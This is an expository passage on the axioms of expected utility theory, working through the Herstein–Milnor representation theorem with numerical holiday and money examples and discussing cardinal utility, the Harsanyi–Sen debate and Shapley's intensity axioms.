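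The textbook axiom also covers strict preferences, requiring that xλy ≻ zλy whenever x ≻ z and 0 < λ < 1. To derive this, first suppose that x ≻ z ≻ y. By continuity, some mixture xμy, with μ strictly between 0 and 1, is as good as z. Replacing z by this mixture turns zλy into x(μλ)y, which contains less x than xλy and is therefore worse. If y is the best of the three, we can replace x by a mixture of y and z in the same way. If y lies strictly between x and z, then xλy is better than y and zλy is worse. If y ties with x, then xλy ties with y and zλy is still worse than y. If y ties with z, then zλy ties with y and xλy is still better than y.

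### Other forms of continuity

Once independence holds at every weight, several continuity conditions do the same job. Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, show that a ranking of a mixture set has a linear utility exactly when it is complete, transitive, independent at every weight and satisfies any one of these:

- Mixture continuity.
- An Archimedean condition. If x ≻ y, then x is still better than y after one adds a small enough share of any third alternative to x, and also after one adds a small enough share of it to y.
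- A condition based on the work of the economist Herman Wold in the 1940s. If x ≻ y, something lies strictly between them, and for any z strictly between them some mixture of x and y is exactly as good as z.

Wold's condition comes closest to a method of measurement, because it guarantees that there are odds at which a gamble on x and y is exactly as good as z.

The Archimedean condition in this list is stronger than the textbook one, which applies only when a person ranks three alternatives strictly. Suppose someone prefers a certain win to any smaller chance of winning and finds all smaller chances equally good, including no chance. This person never ranks three alternatives strictly, so the textbook condition is satisfied. Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom is satisfied too, since mixing two smaller chances equally with the same third chance gives two smaller chances again. Yet this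 person has no linear utility, because a 50% chance would have to be worth the average of a certain win and no chance, which is more than this person thinks it is worth.

The textbook axioms exclude this case because they require independence for strict preferences. A certain win is better than no chance of winning, so after mixing each equally with no chance, a 50% chance of winning should be better than a 0% chance. Herstein and Milnor's theorem would therefore be false if the textbook Archimedean condition replaced mixture continuity in their list of axioms.

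### Which axioms choices can refute

Three choices can refute transitivity if a person strictly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Independence is harder to test in Herstein and Milnor's form because it starts with a person who is indifferent between two options. A single choice can't establish that, since someone who takes tea over coffee may prefer it or may be indifferent.

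The full version of independence, with strict preferences, is easier to test, and Allais's examples test it. But it follows from all three axioms together, so a violation doesn't show which of them failed. The person who ranked a certain win last, for example, violated the full version but satisfied Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom.

No finite set of choices can refute continuity on its own. If the choices contain no cycle, we can assign the options numbers that match the order of preference, then assign numbers to all other mixtures so that the values change without a jump. The driver who refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death might accept one in a billion, and someone who refuses that too might accept one in a trillion. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, call mixture continuity and the Archimedean condition "empirically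 non-falsifiable in principle".

Observed choices cannot refute completeness either, but for a different reason. A person who has to pick one of two options will pick one, whether or not they can compare them. If they are allowed to decline, they may do so because they find the options equally good rather than because they cannot compare them. Asking them directly gives a report of their preferences, which is a different kind of evidence from a choice.

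Qin and Shubik, however, describe Herstein and Milnor's axioms as "amenable to experimental testing". The axioms can be tested as a group. Suppose someone prefers no chance of a prize to a certain win, but prefers a 75% chance to a 25% chance. No linear utility fits these two choices, so at least one axiom fails. If we keep weak order, we can keep independence by giving up continuity, as in the example of the person who dislikes certain wins, or keep continuity by giving up independence, with a utility that falls, rises and falls again as the chance of winning increases.

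The comparisons used to train a reward model usually contain no mixtures, so they can't test independence or continuity. They can still reveal a cycle, which would violate transitivity.

### How much of the weak order is redundant

Continuity has consequences for the other axioms, even though it looks like a technical assumption. Galaabaatar and colleagues prove that if a person strictly prefers at least one alternative to another, and the person's preferences satisfy both mixture continuity and their Archimedean condition, then those preferences must be complete and fully transitive. They also assume that ties are transitive and that strict preference carries over ties, so that x ≻ y ~ z implies x ≻ z, and x ~ y ≻ z implies x ≻ z. On a mixture set, the usual independence axiom can replace the assumption that preference carries over ties.

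The proof adapts an argument by the economist David Schmeidler. Suppose a person can't compare a and b but prefers both to y. Start with y and gradually mix in a. At first the mixture is worse than both a and b. If this stopped being true at some boundary, then by mixture continuity the mixture there would be at most as good as a and at most as good as b. It couldn't tie with either, because if it tied with a, for example, b would be at least as good as a, and the two would be comparable. So it would still be worse than both. By the Archimedean condition, mixtures with slightly more a would also be worse than both, so this couldn't be the boundary. The mixture therefore remains worse than both all the way to pure a, which would make a worse than itself.

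Herstein and Milnor still needed to assume completeness, because mixture continuity implies the Archimedean condition only for complete preferences. Galaabaatar and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a for certain to b for certain but can't compare any other two lotteries over a and b. This ranking is transitive and satisfies mixture continuity, and independence holds trivially because each lottery is indifferent only to itself. The Archimedean condition fails because a mixture of a with even the slightest chance of b can't be compared with b.

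The opposite case satisfies the Archimedean condition but not mixture continuity. Let the alternatives be the numbers from 0 to 3, and suppose a person finds all numbers below 1 equally good and all numbers above 2 equally good, and prefers the second group to the first. They can't compare any other pair. They prefer 2.5 to every number below 1, however close, but can't compare it with 1 itself.

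Anyone who defends incomplete preferences of this otherwise orderly kind must therefore give up one of two continuity conditions, neither of which a finite set of choices can refute. Aumann considered them equally plausible. The result can equally support completeness or count against assuming both kinds of continuity. Galaabaatar and colleagues see it as bad news for models of incomplete preferences.

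If a person can rank every pair and both continuity conditions hold, transitivity follows from an even weaker assumption than the one about ties, namely that x ≻ y ~ z implies x ≻ z. The person who ignores differences of one cent violates this assumption. They prefer two cents to nothing and are indifferent between nothing and one cent, but they don't prefer two cents to one.

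## How the axioms yield a utility function

Herstein and Milnor proved that a person's ranking of a mixture set satisfies weak order, mixture continuity and independence if and only if some function u, which gives each alternative a number, has these two properties:

1. x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).
2. u(xλy) = λu(x) + (1 − λ)u(y) for all alternatives x and y and every weight λ.

The first property makes u a utility function, and the second makes it linear. Herstein and Milnor also proved that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

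Many later authors replace the original axioms with the textbook ones. Ozaki (2014) does this in *A Proof of Anscombe and Aumann's Theorem* while crediting the theorem to Herstein and Milnor. The change is harmless because both lists allow exactly the same preferences on a mixture set. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) sets out the textbook version for lotteries in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

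The proof builds u from the person's indifferences. Suppose Maria compares four ways to spend her summer break: two weeks in Greece (A), one week there (B), a weekend there (C) and staying at home (D). She prefers longer trips, so A is best and D is worst. She finds one week exactly as good as a 70% chance of two weeks and a 30% chance of staying at home, so B ~ A(0.7)D. She finds a weekend exactly as good as a 40% chance of two weeks and a 60% chance of staying at home, so C ~ A(0.4)D.

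### More weight on the better alternative

If Maria were indifferent between all alternatives, we could use a utility function that gives each of them the number 0. Otherwise, she prefers some alternative to another. We choose one such pair, here A and D, to anchor the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water anchor the Celsius scale.

We first need to show that Maria always prefers a higher chance of A to a lower one when D is the only other possibility. For example, a gamble with a 40% chance of A is a mixture of D and a gamble with a 70% chance of A. If Maria gets the 70% gamble with probability 4/7 and D otherwise, her chance of A is 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. The axioms imply that if one alternative is better than another, a mixture of the two is worse than the better one. The 70% gamble is better than D, so it is also better than the 40% gamble.

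The same argument works for any two weights α and β with α > β. If β is above 0, the dilution rule gives AβD = (AαD)(β/α)D, which is worse than AαD. If β is 0, AβD is just D. Dean's *Risk and Uncertainty* derives the result from the textbook axioms by applying independence twice, first to show that AαD is better than D and then to show that diluting AαD with D makes it worse.

It follows that two gambles on A and D are equally good only if they offer the same chance of A.

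### The break-even weight

For any alternative x that is no better than A and no worse than D, we want a weight λ at which the gamble AλD is exactly as good as x.

When the probability of A is 0, the gamble is D, which is at most as good as x. When it is 1, the gamble is A, which is at least as good as x. Because raising this probability always makes the gamble better, the probabilities at which the gamble is at most as good as x form an interval from 0 to some s. Continuity ensures that the interval includes s. Similarly, the probabilities at which the gamble is at least as good as x form an interval from some t to 1, which includes t.

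If s were less than t, a gamble with a weight between them would be neither at least as good as x nor at most as good as x, which contradicts completeness. If s were greater than t, all the gambles with weights from t to s would tie with x. By transitivity they would also tie with one another, but we have just seen that gambles with different chances of A can't tie. So s equals t, and the gamble and x are equally good only at this weight.

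Asking someone for this weight is called the standard gamble. Maria only compares a week in Greece with gambles, so she doesn't have to put a number on it. If she prefers the week to a 60% chance of A, but prefers an 80% chance of A to the week, her break-even weight lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Further comparisons narrow the range. Experimenters have asked real people such questions, but the proof requires only that the weight exists.

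O'Callaghan (2016), in *Measuring utility without mixing apples and oranges*, derives a break-even weight from weak order and continuity alone, without independence. The proof uses the fact that two closed sets, each containing at least one weight, can't cover the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping. Independence ensures that there is only one such weight. Without it, someone could enjoy suspense so much that they prefer a 90% chance of A to A for certain. As the chance of A rises from 0 to 90%, the gamble goes from worse than A to better than A, so by continuity some gamble in between ties with A. A then has two break-even weights, the one in that gamble and 1, and we would have no reason to choose one over the other as A's utility.

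The gamble can be replaced with a process that involves no chance. O'Callaghan imagines someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to plain water. As a cup of hot water turns into tea over five minutes, there should be a moment when the drink is exactly as good as the coffee. The fraction of the five minutes that has passed by then could serve as the coffee's utility, with water at 0 and tea at 1. But these fractions form a linear utility only if the person's preferences between brews satisfy independence, which is as doubtful as it was for coffee, milk and sugar.

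### From break-even weights to a linear utility

We define u(x) as the break-even weight of x. A has a utility of 1 because it is as good as a 100% chance of A, and D has a utility of 0 because it is as good as no chance of A. Maria's two indifferences give B a utility of 0.7 and C a utility of 0.4.

These numbers represent her preferences. If x is at least as good as y, then the gamble that ties with x is at least as good as the gamble that ties with y, so it offers at least as high a chance of A. The reasoning also works in reverse.

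To show that u is linear, let p be the utility of x and q the utility of y. Then x ~ ApD and y ~ AqD. Independence holds at every weight, so we can replace x and y one at a time without changing how good their mixture is:

xλy ~ (ApD)λy ~ (ApD)λ(AqD) = A(λp + (1 − λ)q)D

The last step uses the rule for mixing two mixtures of the same pair to show that xλy is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability λp + (1 − λ)q. That probability is therefore the break-even weight of xλy, which is by definition its utility.

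Maria's earlier answers determine how she should compare one week in Greece with an even chance of two weeks or a weekend, even though nobody has yet asked her to compare them. She regards a weekend as exactly as good as a 40% chance of two weeks and a 60% chance of staying at home. Replacing the weekend with that gamble gives her a total chance of ½ + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7 of getting two weeks and a 0.3 chance of staying at home. She regards one week as exactly as good as this combined gamble, so she should be indifferent. The utilities give the same answer, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7, which is the utility of one week.

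The utilities also predict strict preferences. A 60% chance of two weeks and a 40% chance of a weekend has utility 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, so Maria should choose it over one week for certain. If the chance of two weeks is only 40%, the gamble has utility 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and she should choose the week. If she chooses otherwise, and her first two answers were accurate, her preferences violate at least one axiom.

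### Beyond the anchors

Now suppose Maria hears about E, a month in Greece, which she prefers to A. No gamble on A and D is as good as E, so E has no break-even weight on the existing scale. But A lies between E and D, so we can ask what chance of E would be as good as A. Suppose her answer is 80%, so that A ~ E(0.8)D. A linear utility must then satisfy

u(A) = 0.8u(E) + 0.2u(D)

With u(A) = 1 and u(D) = 0, this gives u(E) = 1/0.8 = 1.25.

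We can assign utilities to alternatives worse than D in a similar way. Let F be a week of camping in the rain, and suppose Maria finds staying at home exactly as good as a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of F. Then 0 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8u(F), so u(F) = −0.25.

So far we know only what these utilities must be if a linear utility exists for the enlarged set. To show that one does exist, we use the best and worst of A, D, x and y as new anchors, for any alternatives x and y. The construction above gives a linear utility for everything between them. Multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant keeps it linear and preserves the order, so we can rescale it to give A the value 1 and D the value 0.

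With E and D as anchors, Maria's month in Greece has a utility of 1 and her two weeks have a utility of 0.8. One week is as good as a 70% chance of two weeks, which is as good as a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance of a month, so one week has a utility of 0.56. A weekend has a utility of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Dividing these numbers by 0.8 gives the same utilities as before: 1.25 for the month, 1 for two weeks, 0.7 for one week and 0.4 for the weekend.

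The agreement is not a coincidence. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves it by considering where a third alternative z can stand in relation to A and D. Suppose two pairs of anchors both produce a scale that includes z, and that we have adjusted each scale so that A is 1 and D is 0. There are three possibilities:

- If z is between A and D, then z ~ AμD for some weight μ. Both scales are linear, so both give z the value μ.
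- If z is better than A, then A ~ zμD for some μ above 0. Both scales must satisfy 1 = μu(z), so both give z the value 1/μ.
- If z is worse than D, then D ~ Aμz for some μ below 1. Both scales must satisfy 0 = μ + (1 − μ)u(z), so both give z the value −μ/(1 − μ).

The value of z therefore doesn't depend on the anchors, so we can define u(z) as that value. For any x and y, we can choose anchors whose range includes both of them and all their mixtures. On that range, u represents the preferences and is linear. Since x and y were arbitrary, u has both properties on the whole mixture set.

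We don't need this extension when there are finitely many prizes, because we can use the best and worst prizes as anchors from the start. Denti points out that the axioms guarantee a best and a worst lottery in this case. The extension matters when no alternative is best, for example when the prizes are sums of money with no upper limit.

It also depends on being able to mix any two alternatives. In another example from O'Callaghan, a person prefers tea to still water and dislikes any fizz in their water. If the only available mixtures are weak tea and slightly fizzy water, we can measure the drinks better than still water on one scale and the drinks worse than it on another. But no mixture combines a better drink with a worse one, so we can't convert units of one scale into units of the other. A lottery on tea and sparkling water would let us convert them, because still water would have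 a break-even weight on it.

### Merging alternatives that tie

Galaabaatar and colleagues prove the theorem differently. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, they mix indifference classes instead of individual alternatives. No two classes tie, and Galaabaatar and colleagues prove that a mixture set ranked without ties must match an interval of numbers, with mixtures corresponding to weighted averages. The number matched to a class is the utility of all its members.

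This helps explain why the theorem holds even for mixture sets with a strange structure. In one of their examples, the alternatives are the points of a letter L. Mixing a point on the foot of the L with any point on the upright has the same result as mixing it with the corner, as long as the point on the foot has some weight. This violates cancellation, so the set can't match a convex set. But all of Herstein and Milnor's axioms hold for a person who is indifferent between all the points on the upright and prefers points on the foot that are further from the corner. Once we merge the points on the upright, only a line segment remains.

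### From a linear utility back to the axioms

The other half of the theorem is much easier to prove. Suppose a linear utility u represents someone's preferences. Those preferences satisfy weak order because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

For continuity, we can write the utility of a mixture as

u(xλy) = u(y) + λ(u(x) − u(y))

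As λ goes from 0 to 1, this traces a straight line from u(y) to u(x). The weights at which a straight line is at or above a fixed height u(z) form a closed set, and so do the weights at which it is at or below that height. (Either set may be empty or include every weight, and both of these count as closed.)

Independence requires only that if x and z are equally preferred, then mixing each half-and-half with the same y gives two equally preferred mixtures. A utility function u that assigns each such mixture the average of its parts' utilities meets this requirement, because if u(x) = u(z), then ½u(x) + ½u(y) = ½u(z) + ½u(y).

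All three axioms are therefore necessary. Anyone who rejects one of them as a requirement of rationality must also reject the claim that rational people always act as if they maximized a linear utility.

### What the numbers leave open

We could have given A and D any two numbers, as long as A's was higher. Suppose v is another linear utility for the same preferences. For any x between the anchors, x ties with a gamble that gives A with probability u(x), so

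v(x) = u(x)v(A) + (1 − u(x))v(D) = v(D) + u(x)(v(A) − v(D))

This has the form au(x) + b, where b is v(D) and a is the positive number v(A) − v(D). Alternatives beyond the anchors satisfy the same formula. For example, if A ~ xμD, then v(A) = μv(x) + (1 − μ)v(D). Solving for v(x) gives v(x) = v(D) + (v(A) − v(D))/μ, which matches the formula because u(x) = 1/μ.

Conversely, every function of this form is also a utility function. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of au(x) + b and au(y) + b is a times the weighted average of u(x) and u(y), plus b.

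For example, we can replace Maria's utilities with 100u − 20. The last column of the table shows their squares for comparison:

| Alternative | u | 100u − 20 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, a month in Greece | 1.25 | 105 | 1.5625 |
| A, two weeks | 1 | 80 | 1 |
| B, one week | 0.7 | 50 | 0.49 |
| C, a weekend | 0.4 | 20 | 0.16 |
| D, staying at home | 0 | −20 | 0 |

The new scale makes the same predictions. An even chance of two weeks or a weekend is worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 20 = 50, which is still the value of one week. Ratios of differences also stay the same. On both scales, the gap between two weeks and one week is three quarters of the gap between a weekend and staying at home (0.3 against 0.4, and 30 against 40).

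Ratios of the utilities themselves depend on the scale. Two weeks have 2.5 times the utility of a weekend on the first scale and 4 times on the second, so we can't meaningfully say that Maria values two weeks some number of times as much as a weekend. The zero point has no special meaning either. Staying at home had a utility of 0 only because we chose it as the lower anchor. On the new scale, 0 is the utility of a 20% chance of two weeks in Greece.

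The utility gap between a weekend and one week equals the gap between one week and two weeks because Maria is indifferent between one week and an even gamble on a weekend or two weeks. Whether the gaps also measure how strongly she wants each improvement is a separate question.

Squaring the utilities keeps the five holidays in order but gives wrong predictions about gambles. The squares for two weeks and a weekend average 0.58, which is more than the 0.49 for one week. Anyone who averaged the squares would expect Maria to prefer the gamble to one week, although she is indifferent between them.

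The squares work if we calculate each gamble's utility first and then square it. The gamble and the week would then both get 0.49. Squaring preserves the ranking here because none of these utilities is negative. Fishburn points out that any increasing function of a linear utility ranks the lotteries correctly, but that a lottery's number is then not always the average of its prizes' numbers. Maria's preferences can therefore have more than one kind of numerical representation, but the theorem shows that little freedom is left once we require the number for a mixture to be the average of the numbers for its parts.

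### The expected-utility formula

Linearity applies to mixtures of two alternatives, but a lottery may have many prizes. We get the general formula by separating off one prize at a time. Suppose Maria has a 20% chance of a month in Greece (E), a 50% chance of a week and a 30% chance of a weekend. This lottery mixes E, with weight 0.2, and a second lottery, with weight 0.8. The second lottery gives a week with probability 5/8 and a weekend with probability 3/8, so its utility is 5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.4 = 0.5875. The whole lottery therefore has utility 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.5875 = 0.72.

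Multiplying out the probabilities gives the same total directly: 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72. In general, if a lottery P gives the prizes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

u(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

This is Bernoulli's formula, now derived from preferences. It greatly reduces the number of questions we need to ask. With n prizes that aren't all equally good, we can choose two of the utilities freely and find each of the others with one standard gamble. For Maria's five holidays, three indifferences were enough to determine her ranking of every lottery over them.

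The formula is linear in the probabilities, but the utility of money need not be proportional to the amount. Fishburn imagines the owner of a construction firm bidding for a job. Work is scarce, so the owner would accept a loss of up to $10,000 rather than not get the job. He finds a certain profit of $10,000 as good as an even chance of losing $10,000 or making $100,000, even though the gamble's average profit is $45,000. He also finds a certain profit of $50,000 as good as an 80% chance of making $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $10,000. If we set the utility of losing $10,000 at 0 and of making $100,000 at 1, a profit of $10,000 has a utility of 0.5 and a profit of $50,000 has a utility of 0.8. Going from a $10,000 loss to a $10,000 profit therefore adds as much utility as going from a $10,000 profit to a $100,000 profit.

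A higher bid brings more profit if the owner gets the job, but makes getting it less likely. Not getting the job is equivalent to losing $10,000, which has a utility of 0. The expected utility of a bid is therefore the probability of getting the job multiplied by the utility of the resulting profit. Using the owner's estimates of these probabilities, Fishburn finds that the best bid is about $206,000.

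The formula is limited to lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, because we could never finish separating off infinitely many. Suppose the prizes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a person is indifferent between them but likes the number to come from a wheel that can stop anywhere in that range. This person ranks lotteries by the probability that the wheel will decide the prize, so we can use that probability as the utility. An equal mixture of lotteries that use the wheel with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6 uses it with probability 0.4, so this utility is linear and the preferences satisfy all three axioms. But every sure prize has a utility of 0 and the wheel has a utility of 1, so the wheel's utility can't be an average of the utilities of its prizes. Fishburn uses additional axioms to extend the expected-utility formula to lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes.

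## What differences between utilities mean

On Maria's scale, a month in Greece is 0.25 above two weeks there, and staying at home is 0.25 above a week of camping in the rain. The gaps are equal, which means she finds two gambles equally good. The first is an even chance of a month in Greece or the rainy campsite, with an expected utility of ½ × 1.25 + ½ × (−0.25) = 0.5. The second is an even chance of two weeks in Greece or staying at home, with an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

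For any four alternatives w, x, y and z,

u(w) − u(x) = u(y) − u(z) exactly when w½z ~ x½y

If u(w) − u(x) = u(y) − u(z), then u(w) + u(z) = u(x) + u(y). Halving both sides gives the expected utilities of the even-chance gambles w½z and x½y, so the agent is indifferent between them. If u(w) − u(x) is the larger difference, she prefers w½z.

Maria has only ranked gambles. Nobody has asked her to compare getting a month in Greece instead of two weeks with staying at home instead of camping in the rain, so we can't conclude that she wants the first improvement exactly as much as the second. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made this objection in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin (2016) endorse it in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. A difference between utilities has only the meaning that the axioms give it, and none of Herstein and Milnor's axioms is about the strength of a preference.

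### Two people with the same utilities

Suppose Nina gets the same satisfaction from every extra euro up to €100, but she dislikes risk. She finds €25 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of €100 or nothing. Her choices between gambles fit the utility function u(x) = √(x/100), where x is the sum in euros:

| Sum | Nina's satisfaction | Nina's utility |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | 0 |
| €25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
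| €50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| €75 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| €100 | 1 | 1 |

Going from nothing to €25 adds 0.5 to her utility, and so does going from €25 to €100. But the second change adds three times as much satisfaction.

Now suppose Omar's satisfaction grows with the square root of the sum, and he ranks gambles by their average satisfaction. He also finds €25 as good as an even chance of €100 or nothing, because the first €25 gives him as much satisfaction as the next €75. Omar and Nina rank every gamble on these sums the same way. Both satisfy all three axioms, and the theorem gives them the same utility function. That function also measures Omar's satisfaction but not Nina's, and nobody could detect this difference from their choices between gambles.

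One can doubt that Nina's satisfaction column means anything. Most of the dispute over utility differences is about whether it does.

### The old utility and the new one

Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons used "utility" for something like pleasure, and they took differences in pleasure to be real quantities. Vilfredo Pareto, who did much to replace this utility with an ordinal one, still thought in 1909 that a consumer might be able to tell which of two changes was more satisfying, but he considered such comparisons too imprecise for science. When Oskar Lange tried to build a cardinal utility on them in 1934, R. G. D. Allen replied that they "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice", which meant that people would have to make them by introspection and report the results.

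Von Neumann and Morgenstern then derived a cardinal utility from choices, and some economists thought this had restored the older concept of cardinal utility. In a 1954 article in the *Economic Journal*, Daniel Ellsberg argued that the two were different concepts with the same name. The statistician L. J. Savage agreed, warning in 1954 against confusing the new utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations" (quoted in John Quiggin's essay *Expected utility*). Arrow had already called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept".

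Savage and Arrow had no use for the older utility, so they could separate it from the newer one without worrying about how the two were related. Allais used the older one because he thought that explaining a risky choice takes both a cardinal utility for sure sums and a separate account of the person's attitude to risk. Expected utility theory represents both with a single curve. That curve may flatten as the sum grows because satisfaction tails off, as it does for Omar, or because the person dislikes risk, as Nina does.

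### Utility as a measure of welfare

The economist John Harsanyi treated the new utility as a measure of welfare in a series of works beginning with *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953). He proved that, under certain conditions, a society's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' gamble-based utilities. He took this as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, his 1977 version used Herstein and Milnor's axioms.

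The economist Amartya Sen objected that the result "does not yield utilitarianism as such", because utilitarians want to add up well-being, and nobody had shown that these utilities measure it. John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). He pointed out that a person's preferences don't single out the linear utility, since any increasing function of it ranks the lotteries in the same order. Squaring Nina's expected utilities, for example, leaves her ranking of gambles unchanged and makes the numbers for guaranteed sums equal her satisfaction. Weymark therefore calls using the linear representation "arbitrary".

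In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) distinguish Sen's objection from Weymark's. Weymark's concerns the freedom to choose a representation, while Sen's is that well-being may have its own cardinal scale, which need not match the one we get from gambles.

Sen's complaint is the more serious of the two, because every scale of this kind depends on a choice of representation. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility "relatively cardinal" if it is unique up to a positive affine transformation only within a given format, such as the rule that a lottery gets the average of its prizes' numbers. A scale of satisfaction is relatively cardinal too. If four experiences have satisfactions of 0, 1, 2 and 3, we could relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 8 and express equal improvements as equal ratios instead of equal differences. So Weymark's point gives us no reason to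 trust a direct scale of satisfaction more than one based on gambles. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse found a feature of expected utility theory that the objection had left out, but denies that it gives a compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" ever had a definite scale. Similarly, a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide if the phrase means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant, so picking one meaning makes the question clearer. Greaves thinks Harsanyi clarified "well-being" in the same way, by picking a scale for it.

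Greaves also considers ways to fix the scale without gambles. If well-being is happiness, one could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measure whatever in the brain makes people happy. But two states might have many distinguishable levels between them and still hardly differ in importance. A scale based on gambles at least starts from judgements about which risks are worth taking for which gains.

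This defence turns Harsanyi's claim into a definition. By that definition, Nina's first €25 does as much for her well-being as the next €75, even if she insists that the €75 does three times as much. Greaves may be right that the word "well-being" doesn't settle whether we should accept the definition. But if Nina can make such comparisons consistently, they contain information about her that the gamble scale leaves out, whatever we call it.

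Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi differently. They imagine an observer who ranks sure outcomes by people's total satisfaction, obeys the expected utility axioms when ranking lotteries, and prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone affected does. They prove that, if such an observer is possible and people's situations can vary enough, each person's satisfaction must be a positive affine transformation of their gamble-based utility.

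A society of two people like Nina shows why the observer can't satisfy all three conditions. Total satisfaction is 1 if one person gets €100 and the other gets nothing, but 0.98 if each gets €49. The observer therefore prefers giving €100 to either person over giving €49 to both, and by independence also prefers tossing a coin to decide who gets the €100. But each person values that coin toss at only €25 and would rather have €49 for certain.

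The result means that utilitarians must give up one of the conditions if people like Nina exist, but it doesn't show that no such people exist. Fleurbaey and Mongin call simpler arguments "question-begging" for assuming the link between the two scales outright. Their own assumption is less direct, but a critic who believes that people like Nina exist has no reason to accept it.

### Comparing improvements directly

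What would it take for Nina's satisfaction column to be a measurement? Lloyd Shapley gave an answer in *Cardinal Utility from Intensity Comparisons* (1975), which Qin and Shubik restate. Shapley starts with an ordinal utility whose values fill an interval, and adds a ranking of changes. We can write (a, b) for the change from b to a, and (a, b) ≽′ (c, d) if that change is at least as great an improvement as the change from d to c. This ranking must satisfy three axioms:

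- **Same starting point:** (a, c) ≽′ (b, c) exactly when a ≥ b.
- **Crossover:** (a, b) ~′ (c, d) exactly when (a, c) ~′ (b, d).
- **Continuity:** the set of all a, b, c and d for which (a, b) ≽′ (c, d) is closed.

The crossover axiom lets improvements behave like differences between numbers, where a − b = c − d can be rearranged as a − c = b − d. If Nina finds going from €30 to €40 as great an improvement as going from €10 to €20, she must also find going from €20 to €40 as great an improvement as going from €10 to €30.

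Shapley proved that there is then a function v whose values rank the alternatives and whose differences rank the changes, and that v is unique up to a positive affine transformation. *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space* (Caldini, 2022) extends the theorem to alternatives that aren't numbers. Confusingly, Caldini uses "measurable utility" for this kind of scale, which involves no gambles.

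We can build Shapley's scale by looking for midpoints. Nina says that going from nothing to €50 is as big an improvement as going from €50 to €100, so €50 lies halfway up her scale. Repeating the question for each half gives €25 and €75. We can also look for a midpoint by asking which sure sum is as good as an even chance of €100 or nothing, but Nina's answer is then €25.

Choices, as well as introspection, can inform these comparisons. In 1955 Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer, and can either trade the toaster for a waffle iron or trade the waxer for a blender. Her choice indicates which trade is the greater improvement. Baccelli and Mongin defend this as a way to learn about strength of preference from choices without risk. But she is choosing between two pairs of appliances, so the method works only if owning one appliance doesn't affect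 how useful another is. In 1965, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried it.

People might also be able to rank improvements without satisfying all of Shapley's axioms. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) allows for this by using a wider class of intensity rankings, only some of which yield a cardinal scale.

### Qin and Shubik's bridge

Qin and Shubik try to connect the scale for gambles with the scale for strength of preference. They assume that a person's preferences over a mixture set satisfy Herstein and Milnor's axioms, so that a linear utility u exists. They also assume that the person's ranking of changes between values of u satisfies Shapley's axioms. They conclude that differences in u represent this ranking. If this were true, anyone who satisfied both sets of axioms would have a single scale for both.

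Nina is a counterexample. Her satisfaction from a sure sum is the square of its utility, and we can give each gamble the satisfaction of the sure sum that she finds equally good. She then ranks (a, b) above (c, d) when a² − b² is greater than c² − d². This satisfies all of Shapley's axioms:

- Since utilities from 0 to 1 are never negative, a² − c² ≥ b² − c² exactly when a ≥ b.
- The equation a² − b² = c² − d² can be rearranged as a² − c² = b² − d².
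- The squares change without jumps, so the ranking is continuous.

But the changes from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 are equal differences in u, while her satisfaction rises by 0.25 in one case and 0.75 in the other. The theorem is therefore false as Qin and Shubik state it.

Qin and Shubik's proof misapplies the uniqueness of u. Shapley's theorem provides a function v for which v(u(x)) ranks the alternatives correctly. Qin and Shubik reason that, because u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, v(u(x)) must equal k₁u(x) + k₂ for some positive k₁. But Herstein and Milnor proved only that all *linear* utilities are related in this way, and the premises don't imply that v(u(x)) is linear. In Nina's case, v(u(x)) is u(x)², which ranks all her gambles correctly but is not linear.

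An extra axiom repairs the theorem:

x½y ~ z½w exactly when (u(x), u(w)) ~′ (u(z), u(y))

In words, two even gambles are equally good exactly when the corresponding improvements are equally great. Qin and Shubik derive this equivalence in a remark from the linearity of u. But linearity only shows that the utility differences are equal, not that the improvements feel equally great, which is the question at issue. If we assume the equivalence as an axiom, the midpoint a person finds by comparing gambles is always the midpoint found by comparing improvements. Repeated halving and continuity then make the two scales agree everywhere. This agreement depends on the added axiom, which Nina violates.

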